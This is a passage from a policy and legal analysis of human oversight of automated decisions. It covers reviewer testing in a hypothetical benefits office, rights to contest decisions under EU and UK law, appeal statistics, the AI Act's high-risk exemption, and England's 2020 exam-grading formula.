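| Rates of agreement and disagreement between staff | Both decisions in each double review, and how a third person settled any dispute |

Some of these items need adapting. The EDPS names the error detection rate as an indicator but not the false override rate, so an office that followed its examples literally could reward the suspicious team. It also calls for more than one person to independently oversee decisions with legal effects. Every decision in the benefits office has a legal effect, and reviewing all 1,000 applications twice would leave staff four and a half minutes per review. Even a 10 per cent sample of all decisions would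 take 50 hours a week at half an hour per file, a third of the staff's time. The office could reasonably start with a smaller sample and explain why.

The EDPS sets no pass marks, so an office could meet every item on its checklist even if its reviewers caught only 20 per cent of errors. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe this as the general weakness of checklists. An auditor can easily confirm that reviewers have been told about automation bias, or that a stop button exists, without learning whether the reviewers catch errors. Testing reviewers directly shows whether they do, but it costs more, needs people who know how to run such studies, and may have to be repeated whenever the system or the staff change. They suggest combining the two methods, for example by testing where a checklist gives no clear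 result. For a system whose decisions affect whether people can pay their rent, the planted errors alone would be an inexpensive addition to a checklist.

### Records for an inspector

The ICO expects organisations to record how a person was involved, and an inspector could use these records to reconstruct individual decisions. For each application, the office should keep the recommendation, the model version that produced it, and what the reviewer could see at the time. It should also keep the reviewer's first judgement, the final decision, the reason for it and any later correction. If the office records only overrides, the inspector cannot tell whether anybody examined the other applications.

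Review times are useful mainly for identifying cases that were not properly reviewed, since a reviewer who had a file open for four seconds did not assess it. Records of which documents the reviewer opened are better evidence of whether they assessed the case, especially alongside a written reason that refers to those documents.

The inspector should also see the office's test results, including the bad ones, and what the office did about them. Langer, Lazar and Baum warn that without concrete standards, an organisation can justify almost any arrangement afterwards as the best possible. Setting a written target before the test makes that much harder. Gaube and colleagues offer a template for recording who monitors what, how often, and who may intervene. When they applied it to a hiring system, they found that two people shared formal responsibility for oversight in a way that could let each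 rely on the other.

### When to redesign or withdraw the system

The office should decide in advance which results would make it change the review. The clearest case is when reviewers add more errors than they remove. With a false override rate of 5 per cent, they make about 13 new errors a week, so they have to correct at least 13 of the 45 existing errors, a hit rate of 28 per cent, to break even. Below that rate, the office should redesign the review, unless the errors reviewers correct are much more harmful than those they add. Finding 35 of the 50 planted errors would put the hit rate well above 28 per cent, even at the bottom of the interval.

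The remedy for a poor result depends on its cause. If reviewers have a low d′, they can't tell wrong recommendations from right ones, and urging them to be more critical will only produce more false overrides. They may need documents the screen doesn't show, or training on the errors they miss. If their d′ is good but they rarely override, their threshold for overriding is probably too high, perhaps because a manager discourages disagreement. If they do better without the recommendations, the office should stop showing recommendations on that type of file.

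Sometimes the model is at fault. The EDPS says that a system which needs frequent human intervention to work correctly or avoid harm is deficient and should not go into production until the risks have been dealt with, but it doesn't define "frequent". The careful team's 15 per cent should not count against the model by itself, because the routing rule picks out doubtful applications. But if reviewers had to change 15 per cent of all 1,000 recommendations to get the right results, the office would have bought a poor model, and its staff's corrections would be hiding the problem.

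An organization can withdraw an AI tool from some cases and keep using it for others. In an example from radiology, Gaube and colleagues describe a clinical lead who suspends an AI tool for the conditions it handles badly and reports the problem to the vendor. The benefits office could likewise stop using its model for seasonal workers if the model kept making mistakes about them that reviewers could not catch. Staff would decide those applications without the model until a new version passed the same tests, and would reopen the earlier refusals to check whether any were wrong.

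## Reviewing a decision when the affected person objects

Even with the careful team, the benefits office makes about 41 wrong decisions a week, 26 on the routed applications and 15 on the 700 that no reviewer sees. Some of these are refusals, and an applicant may spot the mistake at once because she knows, for example, why two months' wages arrived in April. Review on request lets her tell somebody who can change the result.

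### What changes when the applicant has to ask

When review comes before the decision, the office starts it and can ensure that every file is reviewed. A review on request starts only if the applicant knows about the decision, suspects a mistake and has the energy to pursue it. Hardly anyone objects to receiving money, so objections will not reveal grants made by mistake.

The ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), part of the British regulator's draft guidance, uses "human intervention" only for the human role after a solely automated significant decision. It calls the earlier role "human involvement". Spot checks do not count as intervention, however thorough, because the affected person does not start them.

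The reviewer can also reconsider more of the case, because the person objecting can add evidence to the file. Someone who checks a recommendation in advance often has only the existing file. The ICO says the reviewer should consider the data the system used and any new evidence from the affected person. A reviewer who checked only the computer's arithmetic would uphold the refusal of the applicant with the late wages. But even a broad review usually doesn't reconsider the income limit or whether the office should use the model at all.

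By the time of the review, the applicant has already gone without the money. The ICO's draft gives organisations a month to act on a request, and up to two more if the request is complex or the person has made several. If the applicant wins after three months, the office can pay her the arrears, but they will not cover the interest on money she borrowed for rent. An office that reviews decisions only on request therefore needs a fast track for urgent cases, or provisional payments while it considers the objection.

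### Who has a right to a review

When a decision is made solely by automated means and rests on a contract or explicit consent, Article 22(3) of the GDPR gives the person at least the right to obtain human intervention from the controller, express their point of view and contest the decision. The benefits office would need a national law as its basis instead, so its applicants depend on the safeguards in that law or in general administrative law. Under a recital, those safeguards should include human intervention, but recitals are not binding.

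The British rule is simpler because Article 22C requires much the same safeguards for every significant decision that is solely automated, whatever its legal ground. A benefits office there would therefore directly owe its applicants a review.

People in Britain may have another route when a person did take part in the decision. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by the law firm Shoosmiths for London's local authorities, points to the right to object to a public authority's processing of data for a public interest task. If someone objects, the authority must stop unless it can show compelling legitimate grounds for continuing. Somebody has to consider whether such grounds exist, but Shoosmiths acknowledges that this person may examine only the general practice, not the individual decision.

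The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 has a separate rule for online platforms that remove a post or suspend an account. Users have at least six months to complain, free of charge, and the platform must decide the complaint under the supervision of suitably qualified staff and not solely by automated means. This applies even if a person made the original decision. But "supervision" seems to allow software to sort complaints and draft the answers, provided that staff oversee it. Small companies are generally exempt. Users can also take the dispute to a certified outside body, although its decisions do not bind the platform.

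### From the notice to the final reasons

People cannot object to an automated decision if they do not know that one was made. The refusal letter should therefore say that a computer decided the application and explain how to ask for a person to review it. The ICO wants organisations to explain these rights when they communicate the decision. The employers who thought their software only supported decisions would have had no reason to explain them, so their rejected candidates probably never learned that they could ask for a review.

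The applicant then needs an explanation of her own case. The ICO says repeating the general description in a privacy notice is not enough. The explanation should cover which factors contributed to the decision, whether the system profiled her, and whether another organisation's data influenced the result.

The Court of Justice of the EU considered what such an explanation must contain in its *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment of 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month because she had failed an automated credit assessment. She asked Dun & Bradstreet, which had made the assessment, how it had reached the result.

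The Court based its answer on the right of access in Article 15 of the GDPR, which includes "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. It linked this to the right to contest a decision under Article 22(3), because people can hardly contest a decision they do not understand. The company must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step satisfies this requirement. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result.

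A company that wants to withhold information from the affected person as a trade secret must give it to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest against the person's. A deployer that buys its model from someone else should therefore make sure its contract gives it access to this information.

The benefits office could write: "We counted €2,200 for April, from payments on 2 and 30 April; below €1,400 we would have granted your application." The second half is the kind of comparison the Court had in mind, but she can see the mistake from the payment details in the first half. If the office told her only that a lower income would have changed the result, she might conclude that the refusal was correct.

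Next, the applicant needs a chance to add facts. The office could ask her which figure is wrong and let her attach a payslip, instead of giving her a blank box headed "grounds of appeal". She should also be able to explain the problem by phone, because people who struggle with forms are likely to be among those whose applications go wrong.

The review has to meet nearly the same standard as human involvement before a decision. The ICO wants a trained reviewer with access to the original facts and the authority to change the result. The reviewer will already know that the automated decision was a refusal, because the objection reveals it. But the office can still withhold the model's reasoning until the reviewer has worked out the applicant's income from the payslips.

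Finally, the applicant needs reasons for the outcome, especially if she loses. The reply should address what she said about the late wages, since a standard letter confirming that her income was too high wouldn't show that anyone had read her objection. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to give reasons for their decisions on complaints. The ICO's draft requires an explanation of the original decision and recommends a record of the review, but doesn't separately require reasons for the review's outcome.

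If 30 people object each week and each review takes an hour, reviews take up a fifth of the office's 150 hours a week.

### How many people appeal

American health insurance provides unusually good figures on appeals. Medicare Advantage plans are private insurers' version of Medicare, the federal programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. They often require "prior authorization", meaning the insurer must approve a treatment before the patient receives it. The figures cover these decisions whether or not software was involved, so they are evidence about how people respond to refusals, not about AI.

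KFF, a health policy organisation, found in *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* that Medicare Advantage insurers refused 12 per cent of standard prior authorisation requests. Patients rarely appealed, but 67 per cent of the appealed refusals were overturned. In privately run Medicaid plans, which serve people on low incomes, 47 per cent of appealed refusals were overturned. According to LeadingAge, an association of non-profit care providers, the data cover 2025 and come from 14 companies with about 71 million members.

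Medicare Advantage insurers wholly or partly refused 4.1 million prior authorization requests in 2024, or 7.7 per cent, according to *MA insurers made 53 million prior authorization determinations in 2024*, a notice from the American Hospital Association (AHA). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 per cent of these refusals, and 80.7 per cent of the appeals succeeded at least in part. The shares for 2023 were almost the same, at 11.7 and 81.7 per cent, according to AHA's *KFF* (2025).

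The success rate of appeals may not have fallen from 81 to 67 per cent in 2025, because the two figures come from different sources. The newer figures come from a new disclosure rule, and the 12 per cent refusal rate covers only standard requests. The earlier figures came from data that insurers report to the federal agency in charge of Medicare. *53 million Medicare Advantage prior authorization requests in 2024*, from Becker's, notes that they left out claims for treatment patients had already received, which is the kind of claim Cigna refused in bulk.

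The success rate of appeals also varies between insurers. California Insider's *Medicare Advantage Denials Hit Six Year High* reports that two large insurers, Centene and CVS Health, reversed more than 90 per cent of the refusals that people appealed. Since January 2026, insurers have had to give specific reasons for each refusal. Later figures may show whether this leads more people to appeal.

### Why successful appeals do not reveal the error rate

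These figures cover only the refusals that people chose to appeal. Someone with a strong case and a determined doctor is more likely to appeal than someone who suspects that the refusal was right, so appealed refusals are probably wrong more often than the rest. The figures therefore don't show that about four in five of all the insurers' refusals are wrong.

In 2024, successful appeals overturned about 380,000 of the 4.1 million refusals, or 9.3 per cent. The error rate was therefore 9.3 per cent if every other refusal was correct, and about 98 per cent if everyone who did not appeal was also wrongly refused. Neither extreme is believable, but narrowing the range requires more than the appeal figures.

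Two hypothetical benefits offices each refuse 300 people a week. At each office, 30 of those people appeal to reviewers who always reach the right answer.

| | First office | Second office |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusals | 30 | 150 |
| Wrongly refused people who appeal | 24 | 24 |
| Rightly refused people who appeal | 6 | 6 |
| Successful appeals | 24 of 30 | 24 of 30 |
| Wrong refusals that remain | 6 | 126 |

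Both have an appeal rate of 10 per cent and a success rate of 80 per cent, but the second makes five times as many mistakes. Perhaps its letters are harder to understand, so fewer of the people who were wrongly refused realise they have grounds to appeal.

A successful appeal does not always show that the insurer handled the original claim badly. The insurer may give way because arguing costs more than the treatment. Or a doctor may send in a missing record, which shows that the outcome was wrong but not that the insurer mishandled the papers it had.

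A high success rate for appeals is still a good reason to investigate. The ICO says that if reviewers regularly change decisions after a challenge, the system may have a problem that needs fixing. To find the error rate, the office that made the decisions has to review a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed.

### Informed and independent reviewers

The UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights found in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) that people often do not know that AI affected a decision about them. In its summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the committee warned that this lack of transparency and the lack of effective ways to challenge decisions endanger the right to an effective remedy.

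The Committee also says that the "mere presence" of a human in the loop does not amount to meaningful involvement or intervention. According to *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026), the Committee wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers need permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

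A colleague who works out the applicant's income before seeing the model's figure may be independent of the system's output but not of the organisation. Article 22C requires intervention "on the part of the controller", so the reviewer can be one of the office's own staff, with the same manager and targets as everyone else. The Committee's standard would improve such a review, but an applicant who distrusts the office itself still needs an outside tribunal or court.

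Rijo (2026) reports in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* that the Committee's 20 recommendations include a duty to state when a system with significant effects uses AI and to explain fully what it is for. The Committee also wants stronger data protection rules on automated decisions and a single AI regulator that people can contact with concerns. The government would need to act on all of these, and its response was due by 14 November. In Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026), published on 1 December, campaigners complain that the government had not responded.

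### The duty to inquire before signing

Article 22C does not help an applicant if an official meaningfully considered her case, even if the model's recommendation strongly influenced the result. Huq (2026) argues in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs* that English public law can help such an applicant, because it requires officials to take reasonable steps to find out what they need to know to make a decision.

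The duty to make reasonable inquiries comes from a dispute over grammar schools in Tameside, near Manchester, which the House of Lords decided in 1976 (reported in 1977). A newly elected council dropped its predecessor's plan to abolish selective schools, which left it little time to choose pupils for them. Teachers threatened not to cooperate. The education secretary considered the council's decision unreasonable and ordered it to carry out the old plan, but he had not established whether the council could select pupils adequately without the teachers' help. The Lords ruled against him. Lord Diplock asked whether the minister had put the right question to himself and taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it.

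Huq applies this to an official who signs an AI recommendation. If the recommendation materially influences the decision, the authority should inquire into the applicant's circumstances and whether the system is suitable and reliable. How much it must investigate depends on the statute and on how heavily it relies on the system. A benefits office that had never asked how often its model was wrong would be in a similar position to the minister. *AI in local decision making*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, warns that an authority may struggle to defend a decision if it cannot explain where its key inputs came from or how good they are.

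The main obstacle is that courts give authorities wide discretion. In the *Plantagenet Alliance* case of 2014, about the reburial of Richard III, the High Court held that the authority decides what inquiries to make. A court will intervene only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information, even if further inquiries would have been sensible. The office could reply that it tested the model before buying it, found it right 94 per cent of the time, and did not need each official to test it again.

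The Court of Appeal said in *Balajigari* (2019) that the wider an authority's discretion, the more important it is to have the relevant information. This supports Huq's argument more strongly where officials weigh many circumstances than where a benefit depends on a fixed income limit. The law firm Pinsent Masons points to a related rule for wide powers, under which an official who could choose among several outcomes unlawfully restricts their own discretion by only accepting or rejecting an algorithm's recommendation.

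The legal scholar Paul Craig doubts that the usual standard is strict enough, and suggests closer review where AI threatens fundamental rights or other important interests. Huq thinks the existing standard can adapt, because once an authority relies substantially on a system, information about the system's reliability becomes central. There are signs that courts will expect more of authorities when the stakes are high. *The Tameside Duty Under the Adults At Risk Policy* (Kumar-Banerjee, 2026) describes a recent case suggesting that the home secretary has a heavier duty of inquiry in some decisions to detain migrants.

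Even if Huq is right, the argument would help few applicants. They would first have to find out that the office used a model, and courts normally expect people to use an ordinary appeal before asking for judicial review. A successful claim usually leads to a new decision, which could be another refusal. The argument would be strongest against an office that had evidence of a problem and ignored it. If the office's own sample showed that the model wrongly refused a third of seasonal workers, and officials kept signing those refusals without opening the payslips, the office would struggle to show that it had asked enough.

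## What follows in law from calling AI a tool that serves people

English public law treats the official who signs a refusal as the person who decided it, and the model as something the official used. EU institutions have expressed a similar idea by calling AI a tool that serves people, much as the 1995 Data Protection Directive described data processing. Several rules use this idea to protect the public, but it also supports an exemption from the AI Act's strictest duties.

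### From ethics guidelines to the AI Act

In April 2019 an independent expert group appointed by the European Commission published ethics guidelines for AI, with human agency and oversight as the first of seven requirements. The Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), which introduced the guidelines, called AI "a tool that has to serve people". It also said that they were non-binding and created no new legal obligations. The Commission had a commercial reason to support the idea as well, since it hoped that "a brand of human-centric, trustworthy AI" would help European companies compete.

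In a resolution of 19 May 2021, the European Parliament called for AI to become "an instrument that serves people". The culture committee had tabled the text as the European Parliament's *Report on artificial intelligence in education, culture and the audiovisual sector* (2021). Members adopted it by 623 votes to 12, with 61 abstentions, according to Parltrack, a website that follows the Parliament's work. Its lead author, Sabine Verheyen, called AI "a good servant but a bad master" in the EPP Group's *Regulated Artificial Intelligence is the future of education and culture* (2021).

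Many of the resolution's general principles apply beyond schools and museums. The Parliament wanted AI to be free of built-in bias and regularly audited by independent bodies, and it wanted public consultations or impact assessments before public bodies buy a system. It said authorities should have to explain automated decisions about individuals and face penalties if they do not. It also called for human verification and intervention "by default" and for a right of appeal.

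None of this was binding, because such a resolution only asks the Commission and the member states to act. The Parliament also asked for a general law on AI, which the Commission had already proposed by the time of the vote. That proposal became the AI Act, and its recitals contain the phrase twice. The official text in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 6 Human-centric technology* is that AI "should serve as a tool for people". *Recital 27*, from the law firm Mishcon de Reya's online edition of the Act, has the longer version, in which human agency and oversight means developing and using AI as "a tool that serves people, respects human dignity and personal autonomy".

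Recitals give the reasons for a law. Courts use them to interpret its articles, but a recital cannot create a duty by itself. Recital 27 also describes the experts' principles as non-binding and encourages companies and others to take them into account when drawing up voluntary standards.

In November 2021, UNESCO's 193 member states adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI, as the trade magazine TVyVideo reported. It does not bind states either, but it deals more directly with legal status. Under the recommendation, ultimate responsibility must always lie with people or organisations, and states should not give AI systems legal personality.

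### Responsibility, correction and standing

The AI Act places duties on people and organisations, mainly the provider and the deployer, and never on the system. It classifies a system largely by its intended purpose, meaning the use the provider intends for it. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), that purpose depends on the provider's instructions, advertising and technical documentation taken together. A company that promotes its software to benefits offices therefore cannot avoid the high-risk rules just by forbidding their use of it in its terms of service.

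A deployer can also take on the provider's duties. The benefits office would do so if it put its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modified one, or decided claims with a general-purpose assistant meant for other work.

In a 2017 resolution on robotics, which the 2021 text cites, the Parliament asked the Commission to consider treating the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons" responsible for the damage they cause. The 2021 wording rules this out, because an instrument cannot owe anyone compensation.

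The 2021 resolution also calls for people to be "always able to control and correct the system's decisions". Article 14 of the AI Act makes part of this a legal duty by requiring providers to build high-risk systems so that a person can override or reverse the output. The Parliament also wanted someone to verify each decision by a public authority, which the Act does not generally require.

Calling AI a tool also limits the roles it can fill. The resolution states that AI must not replace teachers. Under recital 61 of the AI Act, AI may support judges, but judges must make the final decision. EU copyright law similarly calls for a human author.

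### The exemption for software that only assists

If AI is a tool, it seems reasonable to regulate it lightly when it only helps with minor parts of a job. Article 6(3) of the AI Act does this for systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which covers eight areas, including education, employment and essential public services. A provider can exempt a system that meets any one of four conditions. The table applies the European Commission's draft guidelines to the benefits office.

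| Condition | What could qualify | What would go too far |
|---|---|---|
| The system performs a narrow procedural task | Turning scanned letters into text, filing them in fixed folders, returning incomplete forms | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
| It improves the result of completed human work | Making the wording of an official's finished decision clearer | Replacing the official's refusal with a grant |
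| It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them | Showing staff where a completed decision differs from similar ones | Working out new criteria from past decisions and proposing a different result |
| It performs a preparatory task | Finding the legal provisions on income | Recommending how to decide the application |

The third condition allows the software the largest role, because its output may lead an official to change a decision. But a person must complete the assessment first, and another "proper" human review must come before any change. The Commission takes this to mean a meaningful and comprehensive review of both the evidence behind the original decision and the software's comparison.

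Whether a task counts as preparatory depends on how close the software comes to deciding the case. Software that supplies general information may qualify for the exemption. If it evaluates a particular applicant or recommends a result, the Commission considers its role decisive and the exemption unavailable.

The benefits office's model would fail this test because it recommends granting or refusing each application. Adding a reviewer would not help, since the Commission holds that a provider cannot make a system low-risk simply by requiring human involvement. The human's role matters only as evidence of what the software does, for example that it improves work an official had already finished.

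Software that meets one of the conditions still loses the exemption if it profiles people. Profiling has the same meaning here as in the GDPR. Sorting people by age would not necessarily count as profiling. A customs system that assesses the risk of a consignment from its route and contents would not count either, because it does not evaluate a person.

A tool can remain high-risk because it profiles the people who make the decisions rather than the people the decisions are about. In one of the Commission's examples, an employer uses software to find recruitment decisions that depart from its usual pattern. The software might satisfy the third condition, but it remains high-risk because it also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics. The benefits office would have the same problem if a tool for comparing past decisions also assessed the officials who made them.

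Providers decide for themselves whether the exemption applies, as the law firm Freshfields notes, although national authorities supervise them. A provider that uses the exemption must still document its assessment and register the system in a public database, according to *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, a guide from the compliance software company Secure Privacy. The GDPR applies to exempt systems in the same way as to high-risk ones.

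The Commission's reading could change. It published the guidelines as a draft in May 2026 and took comments until 23 July. The guidelines are not binding, and the Court of Justice has the final say on what Article 6(3) means. The Commission can also modify the four conditions.

### What a recital can do

One objection to the phrase is that it has almost no legal effect, because it appears only in recitals and non-binding documents. An applicant could not overturn a refusal by arguing that the model had failed to serve her.

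Recitals can still affect how an article is interpreted. Article 6(3) does not define a "preparatory task", so the Commission relies on recital 53, under which the software's possible impact on the later assessment must be very low. Under the same recital, software does not materially influence a decision if it does not affect the decision's substance. A provider that wants to call its ranking software preparatory would have to argue against this reading.

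Recital 6 is too general to help in the same way. The phrase "a tool for people" does not identify which people the tool should serve. A provider could argue that software that sorts claims by likelihood of fraud serves overworked officials and taxpayers. An applicant whose claim the software puts last could answer that it does not serve her. The recital gives a court no way to choose between these arguments.

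*The European Normative Response to the Data Society* (Gulotta, 2026) examines whether the EU's rules live up to their human-centred aims. Gulotta describes the AI Act as part of the law on selling products, under which companies check their own compliance and the authorities exercise control afterwards. This approach fits the idea of AI as a tool, but it can leave the public relying on a seller's judgement. Gulotta welcomes the Act's requirement to assess how some high-risk systems affect fundamental rights. She also wants wider use of the precautionary principle, which could stop a technology before scientists fully understand its risks, though she accepts that this might slow innovation.

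### Software that has already shaped the choice

A more practical objection is that a tool can determine the result before anyone makes a decision. If software puts an applicant's payslips in a folder marked "less useful", the official making the decision may refuse her without opening them, having seen only the evidence the software put forward.

The Commission largely accepts this objection in its draft guidelines. The draft excludes rankings, scores and labels of this kind from the exemption for narrow procedural tasks. In recruitment, it treats analysing and filtering applications as one high-risk process when they may restrict access to jobs, according to Cuatrecasas' *Draft guidelines on high-risk AI systems* (2026).

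The rules would still not cover every way software can influence a decision. The draft suggests that software which only finds relevant legal provisions could be exempt. Suppose it finds the benefit office's income limit but misses the rule that wages count in the month the applicant earned them. An official who relies on it could wrongly refuse someone whose employer paid her late, although the software never assessed her case. A summary of her letter would be harder to classify, because the software must select which facts to include.

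Treating every search engine in a public office as high-risk would be impractical. But the office could include exempt software in its own tests, for example by checking whether officials who use the search tool miss rules that their colleagues find.

### Who gets the blame

When a tool is involved in an accident, people usually blame whoever was using it. Calling AI a tool could therefore make it easier to blame officials for errors they had little chance to notice, a problem Elish calls the moral crumple zone.

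Product law offers a partial answer because manufacturers have duties too. For high-risk systems, the AI Act puts many of the heaviest duties on the provider, including the duty to design for human oversight. But these duties do not apply to a provider that validly uses Article 6(3). Although the official's name is on the refusal, the provider of the legal search tool then has no duty under Article 14 to help the official notice that the tool left out a rule.

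The exemption therefore gives the deployer more to check. The benefits office could ask the provider of an exempt tool for its written assessment and for evidence of how often the tool omits a relevant rule. The office should also avoid disciplining an official for an omission that a careful person could not have found in the time available.

### Agents

An AI agent that chooses its own steps does not fit the everyday meaning of "tool" very well. Someone using a spreadsheet decides which calculation comes next, but an office may tell an agent only to process an application and learn later that it emailed the applicant's employer.

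The AI Act can cover agents without settling whether they are really tools. The European Commission's draft treats linked components as one system if together they materially influence a decision about someone, and it explicitly includes agents. Under this approach, a provider could not avoid the rules for high-risk systems by splitting a system into parts and arguing that each one, such as reading a file, sending an email or entering a number, is a procedural task. Only parts that are separable and do not feed into the assessment could keep an exemption.

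General-purpose agents raise a further problem because their providers may have no particular use in mind. The European Commission says that a provider which promotes a system for a broad range of work, without clearly and consistently excluding high-risk uses, will usually have to treat those uses as intended. This keeps an organisation responsible for the agent, but staff in the benefits office still need approval points and a working stop function to control what it does next.

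### Treating the computer as the decision-maker

The alternative is to accept that a computer sometimes makes the decision and allow this with safeguards. Britain now allows this for most significant decisions, and Article 22 of the GDPR allows it in its exceptions. Neither law makes the computer a legal person, so the organisation using it remains responsible for the outcome.

This approach describes many existing systems more accurately, including the software that British recruiters mistook for decision support. An office could also stop paying reviewers to approve recommendations they do not have time to assess, and spend the money on testing the model.

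A 2019 European Commission paper called AI a tool but accepted that people might have less oversight of some systems, provided that those systems went through more extensive testing and stricter governance. The 2021 resolution does not consistently treat AI as a tool either, since it refers to the "system's decisions" and accepts some automated decisions within strict limits.

The alternative's main weakness is that it often leaves the affected person to start the review, and few people do. But calling the model a tool would be misleading for the 700 applications a week that the benefits office does not send to a reviewer, because no official uses the model to decide them.

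## Human decisions in education

A wrong mark can be easier to catch than a wrongly refused benefit, because a teacher who knows the student's work may notice the mistake. According to Cabrera Blázquez (2021), in *European Parliament*, the Parliament's 2021 resolution insisted that teachers must always be able to correct an AI system's decisions, especially on selecting and assessing students.

The committee text that the European Parliament voted on went further, stating that AI must not make any final decision that could affect a student's opportunities, such as a final assessment, "without full human supervision". It also called for teachers to supervise every use of AI with pupils, and for a ban on facial recognition in schools unless the law allows it.

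### What became binding

The AI Act lists four educational uses as high-risk:

- deciding who gets into a school, college or course, or assigning people to one;
- assessing what students have learned, including when the result steers their further learning;
- deciding what level of education someone should receive or can access;
- monitoring students for prohibited behaviour during tests.

From December 2027, providers of such systems will have to make it possible for a person to override them. A school or exam board can assign this oversight to any suitably competent and trained person, including an official who has never met the student, because the Act does not require that person to be the student's teacher.

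The Act also bans AI that infers people's emotions in schools and workplaces, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2025, and having a teacher review the results does not exempt a school from it. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines limit the ban to systems that use biometric data, such as faces or voices. A camera system that reports which pupils look bored is therefore illegal. Software that follows a student's gaze during an online exam is allowed if it infers no emotions, though it would still count as high-risk exam monitoring.

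### England's exam grades in 2020

A teacher's knowledge can count for little once a system is running, as happened in England in 2020. The government cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic, including A levels, which largely decide who goes to which university. Teachers submitted each student's most likely grade in each subject and ranked the students. Ofqual, the exams regulator, then had these grades standardised by a formula. The formula was a statistical model, not AI, but it raised the same problem of human intervention.

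For each subject at each school, the formula started with the grades that previous students had achieved. It adjusted these if the current students had better or worse earlier results than their predecessors, then assigned the grades in the order of the teachers' ranking. If the calculation gave two top grades to a class of 20, the two highest-ranked students got them. The grades that teachers had proposed did not affect the results in a class of that size. Very small groups kept their teachers' grades because there was too little data to standardise them.

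Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) shows that the formula lowered 39.1 per cent of A-level grades, left 58.7 per cent unchanged and raised 2.2 per cent. The familiar figure of about 40 per cent is therefore the share of grades that were lowered. Because most students take several subjects, a larger share of students, about two in three, received at least one grade below their teachers' assessment.

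The exception for small groups helped private schools, where 8 per cent of entries were in such groups. The figure was 0.6 per cent at sixth-form colleges, which are mostly large and state-funded. The share of entries graded A or above rose from the year before by 5.4 percentage points at private schools and 0.2 points at the colleges. Ofqual found no evidence of systematic bias against disadvantaged students, but a student at a large college had less chance of keeping a generous grade.

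Teachers could influence the grades only by ranking their students before the calculation. Under the ICO's 2026 draft guidance, supplying such data would not count as human involvement in the decision. MPs asked Ofqual to publish the model before results day. Ofqual refused because schools could then have worked out the grades, according to *A-Levels 2020* (2020) from the higher education think tank HEPI. After results day, a school could appeal if the data were wrong, but not on the grounds that a student was better than the formula implied.

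Teachers were kept out because the government had told Ofqual to keep the profile of grades similar to previous years, as the Economics Observatory recounts, and the teachers' grades were much higher. Ofqual could not have done this if every teacher had been free to correct the formula. But the formula required an outstanding student's grade to fit the school's past record even when that record was weak, and no official had the job of looking for such students.

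Four days after the results came out, the government and Ofqual gave each student the higher of the teacher's grade and the formula's. For 97.8 per cent of entries this was the teacher's. The share of A grades or above rose by 12.9 percentage points from 2019, and private schools again gained more (17.1 points) than sixth-form colleges (9.7 points). Abandoning the formula corrected many individual injustices but made the grades less comparable with those of other years.

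### Who marks the work now

Ofqual's current rules require human judgement in marking. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* quotes Ofqual's definition of an assessor as "a person", which rules out AI as the sole marker. Similarly, Ofqual (2024) says that relying on AI alone to supervise exams remotely is "unlikely to be compliant". Ofqual updated its policy in July 2026 but described its approach as unchanged, according to *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a notice from BATOD, an association of teachers of deaf children.

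Teachers mark some coursework themselves, and their school may let them use AI to help. JCQ's *AI Use in Assessments* (2025), the exam boards' joint guidance, then requires a person to review all of the work and decide the mark "regardless of the outcomes of an AI tool". This rule is stricter than most rules for public offices because a person must review every piece of work rather than only a selection. It also removes most of the time saved by using AI. The guidance does not specify whether the teacher should decide on a mark before seeing the AI's.

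Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (2026) calls AI promising for checking human marking and training markers, but "nowhere near ready" to take over high-stakes marking. Its doubts about AI's capability may not last, since Williamson's *Principles of AI use in marking*, the Ofqual working paper behind this position, counts BERT, a Google model from 2018, among the leading models. The working paper's points about evidence are more durable. Agreement with human markers does not prove that an AI's marks are valid, because the AI might reward long sentences or copy the markers' biases. Good results on one maths paper are also weak evidence that AI can mark an English essay.

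Ofqual is also worried about appeals. Its chief regulator, Ian Bauckham, told MPs that the present system of letting students ask for a second human review would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI were the main marker, according to Sky News' *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat* (2026). This is true if the reviewer has to explain the AI's mark. A reviewer who marks the answer again from scratch needs only the answer and the mark scheme, but the student would still not learn why the first mark was wrong.

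The industry wants to move faster. *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, from the e-Assessment Association, describes a project in which AI agreed with checked benchmark marks on more than 91 per cent of tens of thousands of answers, and referred the answers it marked with less confidence to people. That still leaves up to 900 disagreements in every 10,000 answers. The association does not report how often two human examiners disagree on the same questions, so we cannot tell whether this is worse than ordinary marking.

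Texas uses software to help score written answers on its state school tests, known as STAAR. Keaton Peters described the system in the Texas Tribune's *Texas will use computers to grade written answers on this year's STAAR tests* (2024). The software, trained on about 3,000 answers that people had scored twice, gives every written answer a first score. About a quarter of the answers then go to human scorers: those on which the software has low confidence, those it cannot classify (such as answers in slang or another language), and a random sample to check its work. The state expected to need fewer than 2,000 temporary scorers, down from about 6,000, and to save at least $15 million a year.

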